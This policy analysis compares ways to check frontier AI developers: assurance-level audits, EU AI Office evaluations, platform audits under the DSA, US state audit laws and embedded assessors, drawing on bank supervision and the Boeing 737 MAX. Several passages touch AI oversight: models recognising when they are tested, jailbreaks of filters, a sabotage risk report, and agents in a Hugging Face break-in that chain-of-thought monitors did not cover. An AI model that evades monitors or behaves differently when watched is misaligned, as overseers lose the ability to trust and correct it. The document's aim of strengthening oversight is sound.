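Accountants usually offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Roughly, limited assurance means the auditor found no sign of a serious problem. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets the auditor state that the accounts are right in all important respects.

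A model evaluation is narrower than an audit because it measures a property of a model, such as how many of 100 hacking tasks the model completes. An auditor can use that result, but also has to ask whether the test was sound, whether the company had set a limit beforehand, and what the company did if the model exceeded that limit.

### Internal and external audit

An internal audit team works for the company but reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers it examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that listed companies, financial firms and public bodies normally have one. They saw little evidence that anyone was auditing frontier developers as whole organisations, although outside firms tested particular models and certified some security controls.

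One paper compares internal audits of models, of surrounding systems such as access controls and logging, and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, and findings about governance last longest. The paper puts major model releases about 110 days apart, so a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. A yearly audit of who can stop a release might still be accurate when the next audit begins.

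Internal auditors should be able to see everything, and sensitive material need not leave the company. The company can hire outside specialists for some or all of the work, and the audit is still internal if its purpose is to inform the board. An external audit is meant to give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide that.

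The AI Office could ask a signatory of the Code of Practice for the assurance reports its board receives. These reports may be franker than documents the company wrote for a regulator, at least until the people writing them expect the Office to read them.

### The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and judge its models and working methods by the standards that apply to them. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

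The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor could correctly find that the filter on a company's main chatbot works, but miss that a business version has no filter or that the model's weights are poorly secured. The finding could also be out of date within a week if engineers loosened the filter.

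The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyber-attacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
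| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion |
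| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

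The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is especially important for a regulator. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model but accepts most of what the company says without verifying it, as an official in a dialogue often has to. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and checks that customers get the audited model.

The proposal also asks governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. Other recommendations include:

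- an accreditation programme for auditors;
- careful legal protection for auditors who work in good faith;
- clearer insurance rules for AI risks;
- audit requirements in government purchasing;
- money for research and pilots at the two highest levels.

### What an official evaluation can demand

The AI Office can examine a model much more closely than most outside testers can. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission issues a decision that specifies what access it wants, how the provider must supply it, and the deadline. The decision can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

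The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

Testers who had the weights could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and find out what it can do without them. They could also try to suppress the internal signals it uses to recognise a test.

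The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's use, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider's staff could read the test questions and adjust the filter to block them. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that would also have let the Commission require providers to remove such logging measures, but the final text mentions only disabling them.

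Switching off the provider's logs is risky because they might be where someone would first notice that a test had gone wrong. To avoid repeating UK AISI's mistake of July 2026, the Commission should have its own monitoring in place before it asks a provider to turn anything off.

If the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, it can choose them from an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel. Article 3 requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and to check at least the previous 12 months for contracts with any provider. It must also consider any evaluations the expert has previously done for the Commission.

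These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is useful because many of the best testers, including METR, have worked with developers. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

Articles 2 to 4 cover access to the model but not staff interviews or board minutes. An official evaluation could therefore examine a model's internals more deeply than an AAL-2 audit but reveal less about how the company makes decisions. The Commission would need to issue a request for information to get records such as board minutes. No official evaluation had become public by early December 2026.

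### The four tools side by side

| | Structured dialogue | Request for information | Official evaluation | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI Office chooses to invite the provider | The Commission wants information to assess compliance | Earlier information was insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | A contract, a commitment or a law |
| Compulsion | No clear penalty for declining | Possible fine | Possible fine for refusing access | Depends on the contract or law |
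| Criteria | None necessary | The provider's duties under the Act | Those duties, or the risk under investigation | Requirements stated in advance |
| Access | Whatever the provider says or shows | Documents and written answers | Up to weights, code and employee-level access | Whatever the contract or law grants |
| Who tests | Nobody | Nobody, though the provider may send past results | AI Office staff or appointed experts | The auditor, often with specialists |
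| Output | Possibly nothing in writing | Documents and answers | Findings about the model | A conclusion with a level of assurance |
| Publicity | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Varies; Illinois will require a summary and a redacted report |
| Speed | Possibly a single meeting | Weeks or months | Probably weeks or months | Weeks for AAL-1, months for AAL-2 |
| Consequence | A voluntary change, a commitment or a stronger step | Evidence for a test or a case | Possible grounds for demanding that the provider reduce a risk | None, unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it |

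### One claim through all four

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office, "Our filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons."

In a **structured dialogue**, officials can find out what the provider means. They may learn that the filter covers the public chatbot but not a version for approved biologists, and that "blocks" means it stopped 990 of 1,000 English requests in a September test. This claim is much narrower than the original and clear enough to check, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it yet.

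The Commission can use a **request for information** to get the test log, the scoring rules and a list of every product that uses the filter. These could show that the company counted correctly and tested the version it now sells. They could also disprove the original claim, for instance if the log contains a jailbreak that nobody fixed. But records of old attacks can't show how the filter would respond to a new one.

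An **official evaluation** can fill part of that gap. If testers can reproduce even one harmful answer, they have shown that the filter doesn't block everything. If they fail, they have shown only that it withstood their methods for as long as they tried. They can also run the model without the filter to see how much the company relies on it. An occasional filter failure matters little if the model gives a novice no useful help, but the company depends heavily on the filter if the model gives expert instructions.

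The level of a third-party audit determines what it could establish. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it attacked the chatbot for three weeks without getting past the filter. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the September test, look for the filter in a sample of other products, and check who has to approve a change to the filter's settings. These checks would give the Office a better idea of whether the claim will still be true next month, which a test on a single day can't establish.

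Audit and test results can seem to conflict. A company might pass an audit a month before officials break its filter in an afternoon. Both results can be correct if the audit required the company to test its filter every year but did not require the filter to resist a skilled attacker. Readers therefore need to check an audit's criteria before its conclusion.

### What happened when platforms had to hire auditors

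The Digital Services Act provides the best evidence of how a similar audit duty works in practice. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance". Under the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

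The first 19 platforms and search engines published their audit reports in late 2024. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found mostly favourable opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, with only X receiving any negative ones. Both can be true because a platform can fail on a narrower duty and still get a favourable opinion on systemic risk. Albert's finding is more relevant to frontier AI, since Article 55 of the AI Act imposes similar duties.

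Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented risk assessment and had linked each risk to a response, but seldom judged whether the assessment was right. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, explains how weak the criteria could be. When EY audited Facebook, it had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, so it used the wording of the law and, where available, Facebook's own definitions. For example, Facebook had decided that a user posts illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year.

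Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. Auditors from EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of platforms' algorithms. A similar exclusion in an audit of a frontier developer would leave out the model itself.

The reports also had large gaps. Auditors gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties for four platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating them. The auditors argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit, though it reported that the company had cooperated fully.

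AliExpress was another of the four, so its first auditor gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission later fined it for breaching. The same problem could soon arise with frontier AI if the Commission opens the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it was reportedly preparing. Future audit rules for AI should state whether auditors must give an opinion on matters under investigation.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation, and some were negative. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second year. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, so the change of auditor replaced a critical opinion with no opinion. Changing auditors is legal and can even protect independence.

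Some reactions were more positive. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success, with many companies already correcting problems. Tech Policy Press called the new risk assessments and audits a step forward for transparency. The audits revealed previously unpublished information, including Facebook's definition of "frequently", but were much less useful as independent judgements of risk.

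### Audits of frontier developers so far

Very few outside reviews of frontier developers come close to a full audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might undermine its work. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly.

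METR's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined what the agents had done and why. It was not an audit, because it did not assess whether OpenAI had met a set of requirements.

### Audit duties in US states

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies this requirement to developers above the revenue and computing thresholds in California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

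The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and take no copies or notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report.

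The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials are entitled only to a redacted version, so the auditor may know more than the regulator.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that these audits will measure companies against their own standards. The law lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and internal use of models, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A cautious company that made strict promises could therefore get a worse report than a careless one that promised little. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

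New York's original RAISE Act would have imposed a similar duty by requiring yearly independent audits, but amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's SB 53 doesn't require audits either, although the state's AI working group had recommended them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

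More audit duties may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would have the federal government license auditors, and a Virginia law that directs officials to study a similar system. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal law required audits at least as strict as the state's.

### Objections to audits

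Many critics think it is too early to require audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet.

Even without an international standard, auditors can check whether a company followed its own framework, such as by running a required test before every release. Judging whether the framework is strict enough is much harder, and the platform audits suggest that auditors will avoid this question unless required to answer it. The Code of Practice would be a reasonable starting point in Europe.

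A second problem is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. A ban on paying for good results, like Illinois's, helps only a little, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about financial dependence.

One remedy from other industries is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from a single client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. If every client paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 percent limit and seven to meet the 15 percent limit. That is difficult with so few frontier developers, unless the firm also does other work. A better solution is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment at AAL-3, and wanted progress on alternatives more generally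 by the end of 2026.

The third objection is that audits are slow. An audit that takes four months could describe a model the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes: governance once or twice a year, models at release, and filter settings continuously with automated tools. Auditors would also state which changes would invalidate each conclusion. This seems sensible, but continuous checking needs technology and access that auditors mostly don't have yet.

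Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. For a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue. Finding enough qualified people will probably be harder than paying for the audits.

### When to talk and when to audit

A dialogue should normally come before an audit or evaluation when a claim is still vague. In the filter example, one conversation could stop testers from spending weeks on the wrong product. But if the AI Office suspects concealment, it is better to start with a request for the records, because an invitation to a dialogue warns the provider, and Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express power to order the provider to preserve documents.

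A dialogue is also useful after an audit. If the auditor finds that staff skipped a required test, officials can ask why, who will fix the problem and when somebody will check again. X's rejection of its auditor's recommendations shows that a critical report may achieve little without such pressure. The provider could offer a follow-up audit as a commitment, and the Commission could insist on helping to set its scope and choose the auditor.

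The UK's Online Safety Act has a more direct tool, the skilled person's report, in which an outside expert helps the regulator, Ofcom, investigate a possible failure or understand a risk. A similar report would suit the AI Office when it needs one specific question answered and can't spare its own testers.

A dialogue is enough, and a full audit would be excessive, if the Office only wants to know why a company delayed a release or how it plans to staff a new safety team. Dialogue also suits unfinished safeguards, because an auditor's conclusions about a prototype would soon be out of date.

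A dialogue shouldn't replace testing when a company's case for releasing a dangerous model depends on a filter working. If a good auditor has already tested the filter, the Office may not need to repeat all the work. Before skipping any of it, the Office should read the full report and make sure the company hasn't changed the filter since the test.

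## Regulators placed inside the company

In some industries, examiners stay on site instead of leaving when an audit ends. American slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Such examiners can notice problems that nobody would bring up in a meeting and check for themselves whether a company carried out a promised fix.

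In late 2026 a Hungarian minister, members of the US Congress and the head of Anthropic all proposed something similar for frontier AI. Regulators have worked closely with companies for decades in bank supervision and aircraft certification, including in two well-documented failures.

### How bank examiners work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of several US bank regulators, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team of supervisors to each American banking group with at least $100 billion. These teams may not work on site, but they are in contact with the banks all year.

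The Federal Reserve describes this work in its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors meet managers weekly, monthly or quarterly and read the reports managers use to track risk. They also examine particular subjects in depth, sometimes at several banks at once to compare them.

When supervisors find a problem, they send the bank a written finding. They label the finding a "matter requiring attention" if the bank must fix the problem within a reasonable time, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank replies with a plan and dates, and the finding stays open until supervisors accept that the problem is solved.

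Once a year, supervisors also rate a large bank's capital, governance and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it). A poor rating can limit the bank's expansion. If the bank still doesn't act, supervisors can escalate to a confidential agreement to fix the problem, called a memorandum of understanding, and then to public orders and fines.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019. According to American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed*, 31 of them, including 12 urgent ones, were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many open findings as at similar banks.

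Some of the findings concerned the right problem, liquidity. Supervisors sent the bank six findings on it on 2 November 2021, and these were still open when the bank failed 16 months later. In announcing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about those they identified.

Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, citing the US Government Accountability Office, reports that staff started another enforcement action in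 August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

The bank also changed supervisors at a bad time. It became too large for its regional supervisory team in February 2021, but the Federal Reserve had no defined plan for the handover, and the new team was not due to take over until July. Staffing was also tight, as the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent.

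Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered a different explanation, that examiners already had considerable powers but paid attention to the wrong things. The list of open findings partly supports this. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or access to them. Only one was about the bank's models of interest-rate risk, and supervisors opened it less than four months before the failure. But the six liquidity findings show that supervisors had seen at least some of the danger. They had the information and the powers to act on those findings, but apparently nothing forced a decision when a finding had been open too long.

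The Federal Reserve's checks on its own supervisors did not catch the problem either. Its Washington staff rated the San Francisco office's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended guidance directing supervisors to look at future risks and relevant financial indicators.

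### The Boeing 737 MAX

In Boeing's case, some of the most important information never reached the regulator. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to authorised representatives. AirInsight describes them as Boeing employees with special permission to check for the FAA that designs meet its requirements. They had the kind of access that a resident inspector would want, but they were not independent of Boeing.

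Majority staff of the House transportation committee, then under Democratic control, spent 18 months investigating. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes their conclusion, which blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They found that:

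- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assume four. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and Business Jet Traveler notes that no rule required it to.
- Boeing failed to share that MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to Courthouse News.
- Several authorised representatives did not pass important information to the FAA, and one raised concerns only inside Boeing.

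Better information might not have been enough, because FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, according to JURIST's *US House report faults Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX failures* (2020).

Boeing assumed early on that pilots would quickly correct an MCAS malfunction, so it did not classify the system as safety-critical, and MCAS therefore got less scrutiny during certification. A simulator result contradicted this assumption, but the FAA never saw that result.

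Something similar could happen with frontier AI, because developers decide which risk tier a model belongs in, which affects how much testing and protection it gets. An examiner who checks only whether the company ran the tests for that tier may never see evidence that the tier is wrong.

### *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*

Charnock and colleagues propose that outside assessors work in a developer's offices, with access similar to that of its own staff. The assessors would come from independent organisations, not from government. They would start with the developer's internal use of AI, which outsiders find especially hard to examine.

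| Design question | Recommendation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as intended | Nobody seems to have tried an embedded assessment of the restrictions yet |
| Access | The same systems, documents and people as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; the company must give reasons for refusing a request | Assessors may learn trade secrets by accident |
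| Duration | Continuous, with closer investigation after serious incidents | Few people are qualified |
| Independence | Assessors control their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties to the developer or pay that depends on findings | Many experts have some connection to a developer |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months; the developer can remove sensitive facts but not unflattering ones | The parties may disagree about what is sensitive |
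| Escalation | First to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body | No set threshold or deadline |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why access to the systems themselves matters. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. That figure would probably have reassured an official who heard it in a dialogue, whereas an assessor inside the company could have looked at what the monitors left out.

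METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Some of what METR found would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for responding if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem. Neither this visit nor the six days METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI was a continuing presence.

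Having assessors work on site can be safer for the developer than remote testing, which often requires credentials that someone could steal. Assessors can use company laptops and leave their notes in the building. European Central Bank inspectors work under similar conditions, with a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems.

Developers may still worry about legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could order developers to hand over an assessor's findings too. Employees may also censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels that the assessors can't see. This would be hard to detect, and it could make a long stay less informative than it looks.

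Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating assessors and making them wait before they join a developer, but neither measure is among their core recommendations. Rotation works only if there are enough assessors to take turns. Instead, they propose that the assessors' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

The biggest gap is in escalation, because Charnock and colleagues do not specify which concerns should go to the board or set a time limit for acting on them. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank shows how much this can matter. Reports to government would come later, for serious concerns the company had failed to resolve. Charnock and colleagues expect these reports to be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

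### Three proposals from late 2026

| Proposal | Who would work inside the company | What could follow from a bad finding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team | EU experts | The team could slow or stop a model's development | Informal discussion paper |
| SAFE AI Act | US government evaluators | The government could block a dangerous model | Discussion draft |
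| Dario Amodei's plan | Outside evaluators | The government could block risky training | Proposal for legislation |

Hungary published its paper in October. The team would assess risks while a company was still developing and testing a model, when changing course is usually cheaper than a recall. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued on 1 December that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough and that Europe would achieve more by acting together (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

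The main obstacle is jurisdiction. Most frontier developers are American, and EU officials have no right to enter an office in San Francisco. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, but that would probably require new legislation, because Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let the Commission station staff at a provider.

The US government might also object. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, and the Trump administration had already restricted one of Anthropic's models that summer. International nuclear inspectors can work abroad because governments have agreed to it, and a state must still consent to each inspector. Tanács also wants an international agreement on AI, which would be the most solid basis for a plan like Hungary's.

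The SAFE AI Act avoids most of this problem because the US government has authority over the American companies. It would also cover developers that never volunteered, and make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The new regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so its examiners might face pressure to be lenient with an important industry. Other countries would know only what the US government chose to share.

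Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He had committed Anthropic in September to hosting an outside review team with desks, company laptops and ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. These promises need no new law, so the work can begin while legislators are still debating.

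A company can also withdraw a promise, or choose assessors it expects to be friendly. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic made its September commitment only days after withholding pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Amodei now proposes to put the arrangement into law.

Secrecy is a problem for all three proposals. Bank supervisors normally keep their findings confidential, partly because publication could start a run on a bank. The public saw the list of 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. Publishing findings about AI developers could expose their weaknesses to attackers. The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend seem a reasonable compromise, provided that someone other than the developer can challenge redactions.

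Staff would be scarce as well. Placing two inspectors at each company, as at nuclear plants, would take 10 to 30 people for the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the EU's safety chapter had in mind. That is a quarter to three quarters of the AI Office's safety unit when it had about 40 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, who wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. The Office could start with the two or three companies whose models worry it most.

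### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), an early account of regulatory capture, that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Hosting evaluators would cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. That concern is weaker if only the few developers at the frontier have to host them.

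Capture can be more personal for examiners inside a company, who see the same engineers every day, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This can happen without bribery, because an examiner who likes the engineers and knows how hard they work may find it easier to believe that they will fix a problem next month.

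The FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own experts are a better example of capture than Silicon Valley Bank, where much of the pressure on supervisors came from their own leadership. Even an entirely independent examiner may, like the future auditors in Illinois, have to judge a company by the company's own standards.

Rotating examiners makes close friendships with company staff less likely and brings in people who ask basic questions again. But the team also loses knowledge, which could be a serious problem at a company whose systems change every month. The poorly planned handover at Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of replacing a whole team at once, so a regulator would do better to replace one or two members at a time. Examiners may also be tempted to go easy on a possible future employer, which a waiting period before they can join a company they supervised helps address.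 US law already imposes a one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners.

Written findings make it harder for anyone to claim later that they didn't know about a problem, but they are weak protection on their own, as the 31 open findings show. Fixed deadlines for escalation look more promising.

Suppose the Federal Reserve had sent every urgent finding that stayed open for six months to senior officials outside the supervisory team, who then had to act or sign a written explanation for not acting. Eight of the 12 urgent findings open when the bank failed were more than six months old. The two on liquidity would have reached those officials in early May 2022, ten months before the failure, though the officials might still have chosen not to act.

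Examiners could get around such a rule by classifying an urgent problem as ordinary or closing a finding too early. Outside reviewers could catch some of this by checking a sample of findings. Deadlines also don't help with a problem that nobody has written down, as with the simulator result at Boeing. Bringing such problems to light requires a duty to report results that contradict a safety assumption, and a safe way for employees to go directly to the regulator.

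### Lessons for a structured dialogue

The AI Office could adopt the written finding and the deadline without a change in the law. After a dialogue, it could send the provider a short list of unresolved points, each with a deadline and the name of the official responsible. If the provider had not tested its filter for business customers by 1 March, for example, the Commission would send a request for information the next day, unless a named senior official recorded a reason to wait.

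Officials could learn from the Boeing case to routinely ask about the assumption behind a classification. They might ask which test result fits worst with the model's risk tier, and whether any employee argued for a higher tier. Officials should ask these questions even when the Model Report looks complete, because the provider judges which results are relevant enough to include. If the Office's managers overrule its technical staff after a dialogue, they should also have to record why.

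Rotation matters less when officials meet a company only a few times a year. It would still help to send one person who has never dealt with the company, alongside colleagues who know it well.

A dialogue can't reproduce what an examiner learns by chance from being in the building, but it could lead to a continuing presence there. In a dialogue under Article 93, a provider could offer to host an embedded assessor as a measure against a systemic risk, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. Because the provider would have agreed, the EU could place an assessor in an American office without negotiating a treaty, though US export rules might limit what the assessor could see. The Commission's decision would need to specify who chooses the assessor, what the assessor may see, and how long a serious finding can remain unresolved before it goes to the Commission.
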